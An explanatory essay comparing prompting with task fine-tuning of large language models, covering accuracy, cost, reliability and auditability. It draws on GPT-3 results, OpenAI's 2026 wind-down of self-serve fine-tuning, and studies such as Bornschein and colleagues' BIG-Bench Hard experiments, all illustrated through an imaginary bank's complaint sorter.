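# Prompting instead of task fine-tuning: accuracy, reliability and auditability

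## What prompting and fine-tuning each change

Organisations now use large language models, which are computer programs that continue text, for a good deal of routine paperwork, such as sorting letters, pulling dates out of contracts and flagging forum posts that break the rules. A general model lacks information about a particular bank's departments or a particular forum's rules, so someone has to adapt it to the job, commonly by task fine-tuning or prompting. In task fine-tuning, engineers change the model itself by training it further on labelled examples, which are past cases paired with their right answers. In prompting, they put instructions and perhaps some examples into the text that the model receives with each case, without changing the model. Whether prompting has made task fine-tuning unnecessary depends partly on accuracy. For anyone accountable for the system, it also depends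 on how consistent the answers are and how well an outsider can check them.

### Tokens, weights and the context window

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ after a text $x$ is therefore a product of single steps:

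$$p(y \mid x; \theta) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}; \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers a model uses to turn a text into a set of probabilities. GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, has 175 billion of them. Apart from small rounding effects, the same text and weights always give the same probabilities, so getting different probabilities requires changing either the weights, as fine-tuning does, or the text, as prompting does.

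The weights get their first useful values in pretraining. The developer runs the model over an enormous collection of text and adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next at each position. This reduces the loss, which is the average of $-\log p$ over all those tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, a correct token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, one given 0.25 adds 1.4 and one given 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most.

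After pretraining, information about a job can be in the model's weights or in its prompt. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context*, a tutorial from the company that makes the Claude models, calls what the weights hold parametric memory. The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers: instructions, examples and the case to be decided. The context window, the largest amount of text a model can take into account at once, limits the prompt's size. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to a working memory and counts the model's own answer towards the limit. GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a figure of a million tokens for a model released in September 2026.

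### Two ways to sort a complaint

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 complaints a day and must send each one to one of four queues: Fraud, Payments, Lending or Service. Its staff have labelled 1,200 old complaints by hand. The bank keeps 200 of these for testing, which leaves 1,000 to learn from. (The bank is imaginary, and these numbers, like all later ones about it, are illustrative.)

Write $x$ for a complaint and $y$ for its queue. Fine-tuning looks for new weights that make the staff's labels as probable as possible, on average, over the $N$ = 1,000 pairs:

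$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p(y_i \mid x_i; \theta)$$

The search starts from $\theta_0$, the weights as the developer delivers them, and moves in small steps that each lower the loss on a handful of complaints. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but with the bank's labels in place of general text. The size of the steps is the learning rate, and one pass through all the pairs is an epoch. After the search, the tuned model sorts a new complaint using $p(y \mid x; \theta^*)$, with only the complaint as input and no examples.

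In-context learning does the same job with no search at all. The weights stay at $\theta_0$, and the instructions $I$ and $k$ labelled examples go in front of the new complaint:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \; p\big(y \mid I, (x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_k, y_k), x; \theta_0\big)$$

$Y$ is the set of four queues. The formula is close to the formal definition in *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023), where the model scores each candidate answer and the highest-scoring answer is chosen. It is slightly idealised, because a commercial service usually generates an answer token by token, often choosing each token partly at random.

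| | Task fine-tuning | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | move from $\theta_0$ to $\theta^*$ | stay at $\theta_0$ |
| Text the model receives | the complaint | instructions, examples and the complaint |
| Where the labelled examples go | into a training file, before service starts | into the prompt, with every complaint |
| How the bank changes the behaviour | a new training run | an edit to the text |

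Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, liken fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one. The comparison works if the open-book candidate has to reread the whole book for every question. At an illustrative 150 tokens per labelled complaint, a prompt containing all 1,000 complaints takes 150,000 tokens, and 10,000 such prompts a day take 1.5 billion. Fine-tuning does its main computation before the first complaint arrives. Ghosh and colleagues therefore give both methods the same data but do not try to equalise the amount of computation.

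Zero-shot prompting uses instructions and no examples, few-shot prompting adds a handful of examples, and many-shot prompting uses hundreds or thousands. Brown and colleagues, who established the first two terms for language models, typically used 10 to 100 examples because that was how many fit in the context window. At 150 tokens each, 13 of the bank's complaints would have filled it. Many-shot prompting became possible only as windows grew, and all 1,000 complaints the bank can learn from would now take up about 15% of a million-token window.

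Here is a zero-shot prompt for one complaint:

```
Sort the complaint into one queue: Fraud, Payments, Lending or Service.
Answer with the name of the queue only.

Complaint: A card payment I never made left my account on Friday,
and I have been on hold about it all morning.
Queue:
```

The list of queue names does real work. Without it the model might spread its probability over "Fraud", "Fraudulent payment", "the fraud team" and so on, and a wrong answer with only one common wording could come out ahead. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, added a list of the permitted answers to their classification tasks for exactly this reason. But the prompt leaves something open. The complaint is about fraud, about a payment and about bad service, and the instructions contain no rule for choosing among them. A three-example prompt can supply one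 without stating it:

```
Sort the complaint into one queue: Fraud, Payments, Lending or Service.
Answer with the name of the queue only.

Complaint: Somebody has taken out a loan in my name.
Queue: Fraud

Complaint: My rent transfer arrived late and the branch was rude about it.
Queue: Payments

Complaint: I spent my lunch break on the phone trying to change my address.
Queue: Service

Complaint: A card payment I never made left my account on Friday,
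and I have been on hold about it all morning.
Queue:
```

A person would infer from these that fraud takes priority over the product involved, and that a money problem takes priority over a complaint about staff. Finding out to what extent a model makes the same inferences, and how, requires experiments.

For fine-tuning, the same complaint has to be one that the staff have already labelled, and it becomes one line in a file of 1,000:

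```
{"input": "A card payment I never made left my account on Friday, and I have been on hold about it all morning.", "target": "Fraud"}
```

The field names vary between tools. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, formats the two texts as a user's message and the reply the model should give. It sets a minimum of ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100, whereas Brown and colleagues in 2020 put the typical requirement at thousands to hundreds of thousands. The bank's 1,000 examples look like plenty by OpenAI's figures, though they would have seemed few in 2020.

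On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. Its remaining customers cannot start new training jobs from January 6, 2027, but models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base models. A bank starting fine-tuning today would need another provider or a model whose weights it can download.

The two methods can also be combined. A fine-tuned model can still receive instructions, and Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) fine-tune models on prompts that contain examples (*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*).

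### LoRA

Nothing in the fine-tuning formula requires every weight to move. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA* (the name is short for low-rank adaptation), leave each original weight matrix $W_0$ alone and train two thin matrices whose product they add to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 12,288 rows and columns, it holds about 151 million numbers. With $B$ four columns wide and $A$ four rows high, the trained part holds about 98,000. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. On GPT-3, where Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the matrices, the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The original weights stay unchanged on disk, but the model computes its answers using the sum of those weights and the trained part, so LoRA is a form of fine-tuning, not prompting.

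Whether the saving lowers accuracy seems to depend a good deal on the settings. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning or better. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares the two on classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, and on one model it reports 84.63% for full fine-tuning and 82.57% for LoRA. However, both learning rates were fixed in advance and turned out too high, which lowered LoRA's score on the validation data by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. That could account for the whole gap. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide based on experiments at Thinking Machines Lab, reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning when configured correctly and uses about 67% of the computation.

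### The training that makes prompts work

A model fresh from pretraining might respond to the zero-shot prompt above with another complaint, because on the web one complaint often follows another. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. Developers address this before release with instruction tuning, a further round of training that teaches a model to follow many kinds of instructions.

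Instruction tuning uses the same training method as task fine-tuning but different data. Wei and colleagues grouped 62 existing datasets into twelve families of task and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. They trained a 137-billion-parameter model on the mixture, leaving out one whole family each time, and then tested it on that family. When both models were given only an instruction and no examples (zero-shot), the tuned model beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Training on the same tasks without the instructions led to substantially worse performance on new tasks. Size also mattered, at least in 2021, because instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks.

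Ouyang and colleagues collected training data from people instead of using existing datasets. Forty contractors wrote model answers to prompts and ranked the outputs of trial models. The researchers then trained GPT-3, first to imitate the answers and then to produce outputs that would rank highly. Raters preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred the tuned model 71% of the time even when the original was given a few-shot prompt. Much of the apparent power of prompting today therefore came from changing the weights.

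Every mainstream assistant has been through training of this kind. According to Anthropic's glossary, Claude "is not a bare language model" and has already been fine-tuned. In the formulas above, $\theta_0$ includes that training. The claim that prompting makes fine-tuning unnecessary therefore concerns only the last step, the bank's training run on its own 1,000 complaints.

### Reliability and auditability

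Accuracy is the share of the 200 test complaints that the sorter sends to the queue the staff chose. Reliability means that the sorter gives the same answer when the same prompt is sent twice, or when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning, such as "Choose a queue for this complaint" in place of "Sort the complaint into one queue". Rerun variation is the difference between answers to an identical prompt. Instruction sensitivity is the standard deviation of the model's score across different wordings of the same instruction.

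A sorter that sends every complaint to Service is perfectly reliable but useless. A sorter can also be accurate but unreliable, which is easier to miss because its score can stay the same from run to run. In an illustrative case, two runs each score 90% on the 200 test complaints but disagree about 40 of them, because the 20 errors in one run fall on different complaints from the 20 in the other. The queue then depends on the run for one customer in five.

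Fine-tuning has a version of this problem because training involves random choices, such as the order of the data. A number called the seed fixes those choices, and a different seed gives slightly different weights. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* used 15 seeds for each method. Full fine-tuning averaged 84.63%, and its worst seed scored 83.90%.

Auditability means that an outsider, such as a regulator or a customer's lawyer, can establish what the system did and why. Establishing what it did requires an audit trail, which is a stored record of the system's inputs and outputs and of who changed the system. For a prompted sorter, the record includes the full prompt, the answer, the settings and the model snapshot (a dated version that the provider promises not to change). For a tuned sorter, it also includes the training file and details of the training run. For instance, OpenAI's record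 of a fine-tuning job holds the identifiers of the training file, the base model and the finished model, along with the seed and the number of epochs.

Explaining why the model gave an answer is harder, because a faithful explanation must identify what actually produced the answer, not just a plausible reason for it. Anyone at the bank can read the three-example prompt above and see that it favours Fraud over Service. But they cannot tell from reading it whether the model chose Fraud because of the words "I never made", because of the loan example, or because the first answer in the prompt was Fraud.

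## The argument that prompting makes task fine-tuning unnecessary

Before GPT-3, engineers usually fine-tuned a language model for each task. BERT, which Google released in 2018, could not write a coherent paragraph. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) describes it as a reading model that engineers fine-tuned for each task. Brown and colleagues wanted to drop the fine-tuning step, and the GPT-3 paper opens with their reasons.

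### The case in 2020

The practical problem with fine-tuning is that every new task needs a new labelled dataset, and for some tasks, such as critiquing a short story, a large one is hard to collect. The imaginary bank's 1,200 complaints are labelled only for its four current queues. If it adds a fifth queue for insurance, staff have to relabel old complaints before anyone can retrain the sorter, whereas a prompt needs one more line. The prompt saves less work than it seems to, though, because the bank still needs labelled insurance complaints to test the new line.

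Brown and colleagues also worried about spurious patterns, which hold in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. Suppose the card machines at one branch failed in the month the bank's examples come from. Nearly every complaint naming that branch would belong in Payments, and training could lower the loss by tying the branch's name to that queue. The 200 test complaints come from the same month, so the sorter would score well on them but make mistakes on later complaints. According to the paper, this risk grows as models get larger and training data gets narrower, and a good score on a standard test may exaggerate how well a fine-tuned model does the underlying task. A prompt with only a handful of examples gives a model less chance to pick up such patterns. But a many-shot prompt with all 1,000 complaints would include the branch pattern again. GPT-3's context window was too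 small for such a prompt.

The remaining reason was a comparison with people, who can do most language tasks after a brief instruction or a couple of examples, and who switch easily between tasks, such as by doing a sum in the middle of a conversation. This argument is looser than the other two because it describes what a good language system would be like, and whether GPT-3 was one had to be tested. People can also ask about unclear cases, as a new clerk at the bank might when a complaint fits two queues.

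### GPT-3's results

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on each task with no examples, with one, and with either as many as fit in the context window or a smaller number that worked better. They compared its scores with published results from fine-tuned systems. CoQA is scored by F1, which measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer, on a scale of 0 to 100. The other rows show the percentage of correct answers.

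| Test | No examples | One | Few | Best fine-tuned system listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| WebQuestions (general knowledge) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Natural Questions (detailed facts) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| RACE-h (high-school English exams) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

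GPT-3's most impressive result was on TriviaQA. The fine-tuned system that scored 68.0% could search 21 million documents, while GPT-3 had only its weights. A fine-tuned model with 11 billion weights and no documents to search scored 50.1%. However, trivia questions mostly test what a model absorbed in pretraining, and no amount of pretraining on web text would teach a model how a particular bank divides its complaints. GPT-3's success also didn't carry over to RACE-h, where examples barely helped and it scored over 40 points below fine-tuning.

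SuperGLUE allows a broader comparison because it covers eight language tasks. GPT-3 received 32 examples per task. The table gives accuracy for each task, and the average is the benchmark's own overall score.

| Task | GPT-3, few-shot | Fine-tuned BERT-Large | Fine-tuned record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 71.8 | 69.0 | 89.0 |
| COPA (pick the cause or effect) | 92.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
| ReCoRD (fill in a missing name) | 90.2 | 71.3 | 92.5 |
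| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 80.1 | 64.6 | 93.8 |
| MultiRC (questions with several right answers) | 30.5 | 24.1 | 62.3 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 76.4 | 77.4 | 91.0 |
| CB (does the text support a claim?) | 75.6 | 83.6 | 96.9 |
| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | 69.0 | 71.7 | 92.5 |
| WiC (same word, same meaning?) | 49.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |

GPT-3 beat BERT-Large's average score using 256 labelled examples, whereas BERT-Large had trained on 125,000. But GPT-3 had about 500 times as many weights.

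On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing, which gets half the answers right. Brown and colleagues tried several wordings of the task, and none worked well. They noticed that GPT-3 was generally weak at comparing two pieces of text, and suggested that its left-to-right processing might be responsible. A high average score across tasks therefore didn't guarantee good results on a particular one. A bank checking whether two complaints describe the same incident, for example, would have needed the kind of comparison that GPT-3 did badly.

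For six of the eight SuperGLUE tasks, the researchers also drew a new set of examples for every problem. The scores therefore average over good and bad sets of examples, whereas a bank that uses one prompt all year depends on the one set it chose.

The paper says that results from few-shot prompting had "so far been much worse than state-of-the-art fine-tuned models", but elsewhere it describes many of them as only slightly behind. Each description fits some rows of the tables. More importantly, Brown and colleagues never fine-tuned GPT-3, and left that to future work. Their experiments compare a very large prompted model with smaller fine-tuned ones, so they cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model. The optimism about prompting rested on a trend across 42 benchmarks, in which few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did. If that continued,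 larger prompted models might catch up with fine-tuned ones.

### OpenAI's closure of fine-tuning in 2026

Six years after introducing GPT-3, OpenAI acted as though prompting had made fine-tuning unnecessary. It closed fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 it also excluded customers that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. It ends all new training jobs on January 6, 2027, and shuts down GPT-4.1, including its tuned versions, on January 14.

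OpenAI's published schedule gives dates but no reasons. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI gave developers its reasons. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were "much better at following instructions and formats" than earlier ones. It added that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so it was seeing "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning".

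This reversed what OpenAI had been telling customers. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) advertised "higher performance at a lower cost" from training sets as small as a few dozen examples. That page now has a notice of the wind-down above the text. In a 2025 report for businesses, which Sawers also quotes, OpenAI compared an ordinary GPT model to a store-bought suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit.

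Some of the older reasons for fine-tuning no longer apply. When OpenAI introduced new features for its fine-tuning service, it promoted the ability to train on more examples than would fit in a prompt. An organisation with 1,000 short examples can now fit them all in a million-token context window, so it doesn't need fine-tuning for that reason. The same announcement promised lower cost and faster responses, and it is less obvious what has changed about those advantages.

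### The argument in premises

For any given task, the argument can be set out like this:

1. A prompted model is as accurate as a fine-tuned one.
2. Prompting costs no more, counting both setting the system up and running it.
3. Giving up fine-tuning loses nothing else of value.
4. Therefore, fine-tuning for this task is unnecessary.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is over whether the premises are true, which can vary by task. OpenAI's email is relevant to accuracy and cost, but its claim is weaker than the conclusion, because "fewer use cases" implies that fine-tuning still has some.

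**Accuracy.** The direct test is to adapt one base model both ways with the same labelled data and score both versions on the same unseen cases. In its stated reason, OpenAI instead compares new models with old ones. According to a customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, the only models open to fine-tuning at the time were GPT-4.1 variants, using labelled examples, and o4-mini, using reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers instead of supplying correct ones to imitate). A customer in May 2026 was therefore choosing between a prompted GPT-5.5 and a tuned model from an older generation. The prompted GPT-5.5 could be more accurate than the older model even if a tuned GPT-5.5 would have been more accurate than both. That comparison is still the relevant one for a customer who cannot tune GPT-5.5, but it doesn't show that prompting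 can match fine-tuning on the same model.

The bank can run its own test. A sorter that gets 180 of the 200 test complaints right has an accuracy of 90%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. That is precise enough to identify a bad prompt, but not precise enough to show that two good sorters are equally accurate.

**Cost.** The total over $d$ days is roughly

$$C = F + n \, d \, L \, c$$

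where $F$ is the cost of setting up, $n$ the number of cases a day, $L$ the number of tokens per case and $c$ the price per token. Fine-tuning raises $F$ and often $c$ but lowers $L$, and prompting does the reverse. Falling prices help both methods, but they help long prompts most. Kaliaperumal puts the price of a million input tokens at $60 for GPT-3 in 2020 and $1 for GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's budget model, in 2026.

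Here is the daily input bill for the bank's 10,000 complaints. It uses list prices from 2026 for Luna and 2024 for GPT-4o, with no discount for repeated text. The totals are illustrative because they assume 150 tokens per complaint and 50 for the instructions.

| Sorter | Tokens per complaint | Price per million tokens | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, no examples | 200 | $1.00 | $2 |
| Luna, 10 examples | 1,700 | $1.00 | $17 |
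| Luna, 1,000 examples | 150,200 | $1.00 | $1,502 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 150 | $3.75 | $5.63 |

Three passes of training over the 1,000 complaints would have added a one-time cost of about $11, at GPT-4o's price of $25 per million training tokens. On these figures, prompting is cheaper to run than the tuned model if the prompt contains two examples or fewer, but with 1,000 examples it costs more than 250 times as much. A fair test would compare the cost of reaching the same accuracy, since the cheapest prompt may be less accurate than the tuned model.

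The table omits staff time, which may well be part of what OpenAI means by "cheaper and faster". Rinat Abdullin, a consultant whom Sawers quotes, thinks fine-tuning works but is "too expensive, risky and time consuming" compared with the alternatives. Expertise is also scarce. Jeremy Howard, whose ULMFiT paper helped establish the fine-tuning of language models, said in 2023 that he still did not know how to do it properly and had found nobody who felt they did. But he preferred continued pretraining, which also changes the weights, so he was criticising common practice more than endorsing prompting.

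**Everything else.** To test this premise, the bank would need to measure what an accuracy score leaves out. It would have to compare how much each sorter's results change between reruns and when the wording changes, see what happens to each when the provider replaces the model, and ask an outsider to reconstruct a decision from the records. In the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer who uses a tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters reports that prompting does not produce a consistent enough personality, even with relevant passages retrieved and added to the prompt. This is one person's experience, without measurements, but it hints at a loss of consistency that a test of average accuracy could easily miss.

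Businesses that give up fine-tuning may also lose some control over the model. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) observes that large developers increasingly train models to work inside their own harness, the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions. Fine-tuning gave outsiders an "escape hatch" from the habits this training creates. The essay accepts that for many businesses the gain in reliability will be worth being tied to one supplier. Such a business has still given up some control, so the premise is false in its case even if the decision is sensible.

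### Technical sufficiency or commercial priorities

OpenAI could see how thousands of organisations used both methods, which makes its decision look like strong evidence for the argument, but a company can close a service that still has technical value. Latent.Space's *The End of Finetuning* (2026) treats the closure as part of a wider cut to side projects, after the video product Sora, and adds that it would make sense if computing power was very short. The timing fits this explanation, since Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) had reported in April that OpenAI was reorganising its sprawling product range. Customers without inside knowledge guessed at similar motives, and one in the thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* suspected an attempt to save money.

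Two further facts favour the commercial reading. First, OpenAI also set November 30, 2026 as the end date for its stored-prompt feature and for Evals, its tool for testing outputs. It directed customers to other tools, but if it had acted purely on the belief that prompts had replaced training, it would have had reason to keep the products that help people manage prompts. Second, Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Foundry platform, was increasing its support for fine-tuning. In February 2026 it extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o for existing customers. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), by davevoutila, reports that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through tuned versions of the two models. In May, the month OpenAI began its closure, Microsoft (2026) moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 from preview to general availability,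 for customers it approves. Evidently, it was possible to train a current OpenAI model, and some customers wanted to.

That also makes the falling demand described in OpenAI's email weaker evidence that prompting can replace fine-tuning. If customers can tune only older models, many will move to newer ones and stop tuning, whether or not prompting serves them better. The decline would then result partly from what OpenAI chose to offer.

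Toppin (2026), in *Part 2*, goes further and interprets the closure as an attempt to make customers dependent, alongside other restrictions such as withholding token probabilities from users of reasoning models. This seems less convincing for fine-tuning. Customers can take a prompt to another company, even if it needs rewriting, but they cannot take a tuned OpenAI model, so ending fine-tuning removes one of the stronger reasons to stay with OpenAI.

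The technical and commercial explanations overlap. According to Latent.Space, roughly 80% of AI engineers were probably moving away from fine-tuning anyway, and a service that most customers can do without is a natural one to cut when computing power is scarce. The closure is decent evidence that prompting is good enough for many paying customers, but weak evidence that it is as accurate as tuning the same model, because OpenAI's decision did not depend on the two being equally accurate.

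### Where fine-tuning remained available

Not all suppliers followed OpenAI. Sawers lists Google and Amazon as still offering managed fine-tuning in May 2026, though Toppin notes that the only Claude model Amazon could tune was an old one. Microsoft had also added open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to its service.

| Supplier | Models open to fine-tuning | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
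| Google Vertex AI | Gemini | none reported, though users disputed how well it worked |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | existing customers only |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-5, by reinforcement learning | Microsoft's approval |
| Microsoft Foundry | open-weight models such as Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B | introduced as a public preview |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku | one region |
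| The organisation's own or rented machines | Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6, DeepSeek V4 and other open-weight models | the organisation needs the hardware and the skills |

Under Microsoft's February schedule, GPT-4o training would stay open to existing customers until at least the end of September 2026. Only the option in the last row is safe from a supplier's change of plan, because nobody can withdraw weights the bank has downloaded. That option also lets the bank keep customers' complaints on its own machines for both tuning and prompting.

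## Accuracy compared as the number of examples grows

Many studies since GPT-3 have compared the accuracy of prompting and fine-tuning, and they have reached opposite conclusions. Much of the disagreement comes from how they set up the comparison. When both methods use the same model and the same examples, prompting is more accurate on several sets of puzzles and word tasks if there are only a handful of examples. Fine-tuning catches up at around 30 examples and is clearly ahead by 150. Translation is an exception. The imaginary bank has 1,000 labelled complaints, well past that range, but it may not be able to fine-tune the best model it can prompt.

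### What makes a comparison fair

Ghosh and colleagues set three requirements for comparing prompting with fine-tuning. The task must be precisely defined and new to the model, because public test questions often turn up in pretraining data. Both methods must use the same model and examples, with equal effort spent finding good settings for each. The score must also mean the same thing for both.

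The requirement about scores rules out comparing losses. Suppose a complaint belongs in Fraud, and a fine-tuned sorter gives that queue a probability of 0.95 while a prompted one gives it 0.60 (illustrative figures). Their losses are 0.05 and 0.51, but both sorters pick the right queue. The difference in loss could come from the changed weights or from the extra text in the prompt, and you can't tell which from the loss alone. Ghosh and colleagues instead test whether a model gives correct text a higher probability than slightly incorrect text, keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

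Their objection to accuracy on the same grounds seems too strict for a task with a fixed list of answers. Choosing Fraud over three other queues already means comparing probabilities that one model produced from one prompt. Accuracy on the bank's 200 test complaints is therefore a fair measure for both sorters.

Several well-known studies do not meet the requirement of equal resources. In *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, Schick and Schütze (2020) fine-tuned ALBERT, a model with 223 million weights, on 32 examples for each SuperGLUE task. They rewrote every case as a sentence with a gap to fill, so that the task resembled ALBERT's pretraining. ALBERT averaged 74.0, or 75.4 with an extended version of the method. Prompted GPT-3, which has 785 times as many weights, scored 71.8.

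The result shows that a small fine-tuned model could match a huge prompted one in 2020, but it doesn't show how much of that was due to fine-tuning. The two models learned from different examples, and ALBERT's training also used up to 20,000 unlabelled texts per task, though Schick and Schütze report similar accuracy without them. ALBERT is also a different kind of model, built to fill gaps in a text instead of continuing it.

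Ghosh and colleagues make a similar criticism of a 2022 study by Liu, Tam and colleagues, which also favoured fine-tuning but gave the two methods different models or different numbers of examples. Other studies favoured prompting because they fine-tuned too little. Yin, He and colleagues (2024) made one pass through the training data, and Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) made two to five. Ghosh and colleagues found that the median best number of passes was 7.5 for Llama-2 models, 12 for Opt and 37 for Llama-3. With a small dataset, training for more than one pass would probably raise accuracy a lot.

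*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) came closer to a fair test by using the same models for both methods, from 125 million to 30 billion weights, with the same number of examples. Earlier work had suggested that fine-tuned models cope worse with cases unlike their training data, but it had compared models of different sizes. In the matched comparison, the two methods generalised similarly and the results of both varied a lot. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless list this study among those that favour fine-tuning. They also criticise its measure of success, though in their own study they searched for the best number of training passes but not the best learning rate.

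### Prompting, fine-tuning and both together on 23 tasks

Bornschein and colleagues meet most of these requirements. They used the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that were difficult for language models in 2022. In one task, the model must decide whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the starting point. Most tasks have 250 examples. The researchers kept 100 of them for testing, which left about 150 to learn from. They ran each experiment with five random seeds on three sizes of Gemma-2, an open-weight model from Google.

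Fine-tuning needs a learning rate and a number of passes, and choosing them normally uses up labelled examples. Bornschein and colleagues avoided this by having the model predict each new example before training on it, and keeping the settings that predicted best overall. For prompting, they tried between 1 and 100 examples in the prompt and reported whichever number scored best. That slightly favours prompting, because a bank would have to choose the number without seeing the test results.

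The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Labelled examples | Method | 2 billion weights | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Fine-tuning | 27.3 | 52.8 | 62.6 |
| 30 | Prompting | 37.2 | 57.1 | 64.6 |
| 30 | Both | 55.3 | 68.7 | 72.3 |
| About 150 | Fine-tuning | 50.7 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
| About 150 | Prompting | 37.6 | 56.6 | 64.2 |
| About 150 | Both | 67.5 | 78.7 | 81.8 |

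The extra 120 examples changed prompting's scores by at most half a point. They raised fine-tuning's scores by 10 to 23 points, enough to overtake prompting at every model size.

Prompting's lead at 30 examples is uncertain. The margin of error is about two points, as large as the gap for the largest model. When Bornschein and colleagues repeated the experiment with LoRA for the 9-billion model, the fine-tuned score rose from 52.8% to 59.1%, slightly above prompting. With 150 examples, LoRA made little difference (70.2% against 69.7%). So for the two larger models, fine-tuning seems to catch up with prompting at roughly 30 examples on these tasks.

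The biggest improvement came from combining the methods. In the combined method, each training text contains several labelled examples in a row. For the bank, it might be five old complaints with their queues, followed by a sixth. With $k$ examples before the last one, training minimises the loss on every answer in the text:

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{k+1} \log p\big(y_j \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{j-1}, y_{j-1}, x_j; \theta\big)$$

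The term for $j = 1$ has no examples before it, so it is ordinary fine-tuning. The later terms train the model to use the preceding examples. After deployment, the tuned model still receives a few labelled examples with each new complaint. On a subset of eight tasks, going from no examples to one gave the largest gain, and accuracy stopped improving after about five.

With 30 examples, the 9-billion-parameter model using both prompting and fine-tuning (68.7%) was more accurate than the 27-billion-parameter model using either one alone. Bornschein and colleagues estimate that the combination needs between a third and a tenth of the data to reach the same accuracy.

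The combined method is also less sensitive to settings than fine-tuning alone. With one learning rate and one number of training passes for all 23 tasks, the 27-billion-parameter model's fine-tuned score with 150 examples fell from 72.6% to 66.7%, only 2.5 points above prompting. The combined score fell from 81.8% to 79.1%. Part of fine-tuning's drop may come from the unusual training procedure, which adds examples one at a time. Using a single setting, the 9-billion-parameter model reached 68.1% with ordinary shuffled training and 60.2% with examples added one at a time.

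The averages hide large differences between tasks, and three further experiments by Bornschein and colleagues suggest where they come from:

- **A rule the model can't pick up from examples in a prompt.** In one task, the model reads 20 binary digits and has to track whether the running count is odd or even. The prompted 27-billion model got at most about 2% of the sequences right, even with 300 examples. Fine-tuning reached 100% with about 100 examples, and the combination needed about 30.
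- **Labels that contradict their usual meaning.** When the researchers swapped "yes" and "no" in the task about returning to the starting point, prompting struggled badly and fine-tuning coped much better. A bank could run into this if its Service queue handled something that most people would call fraud.
- **A skill the model already has.** In translation from Kurdish and Bemba into English, both forms of fine-tuning did slightly worse than prompting. The researchers suspect that pretraining had already taught the model to write good English and that further training spoiled it a little.

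On eleven other language tasks, most with 50 to 100 examples, the gap between fine-tuning and prompting almost disappeared. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 82.6% with fine-tuning, 82.5% with prompting and 86.4% with both.

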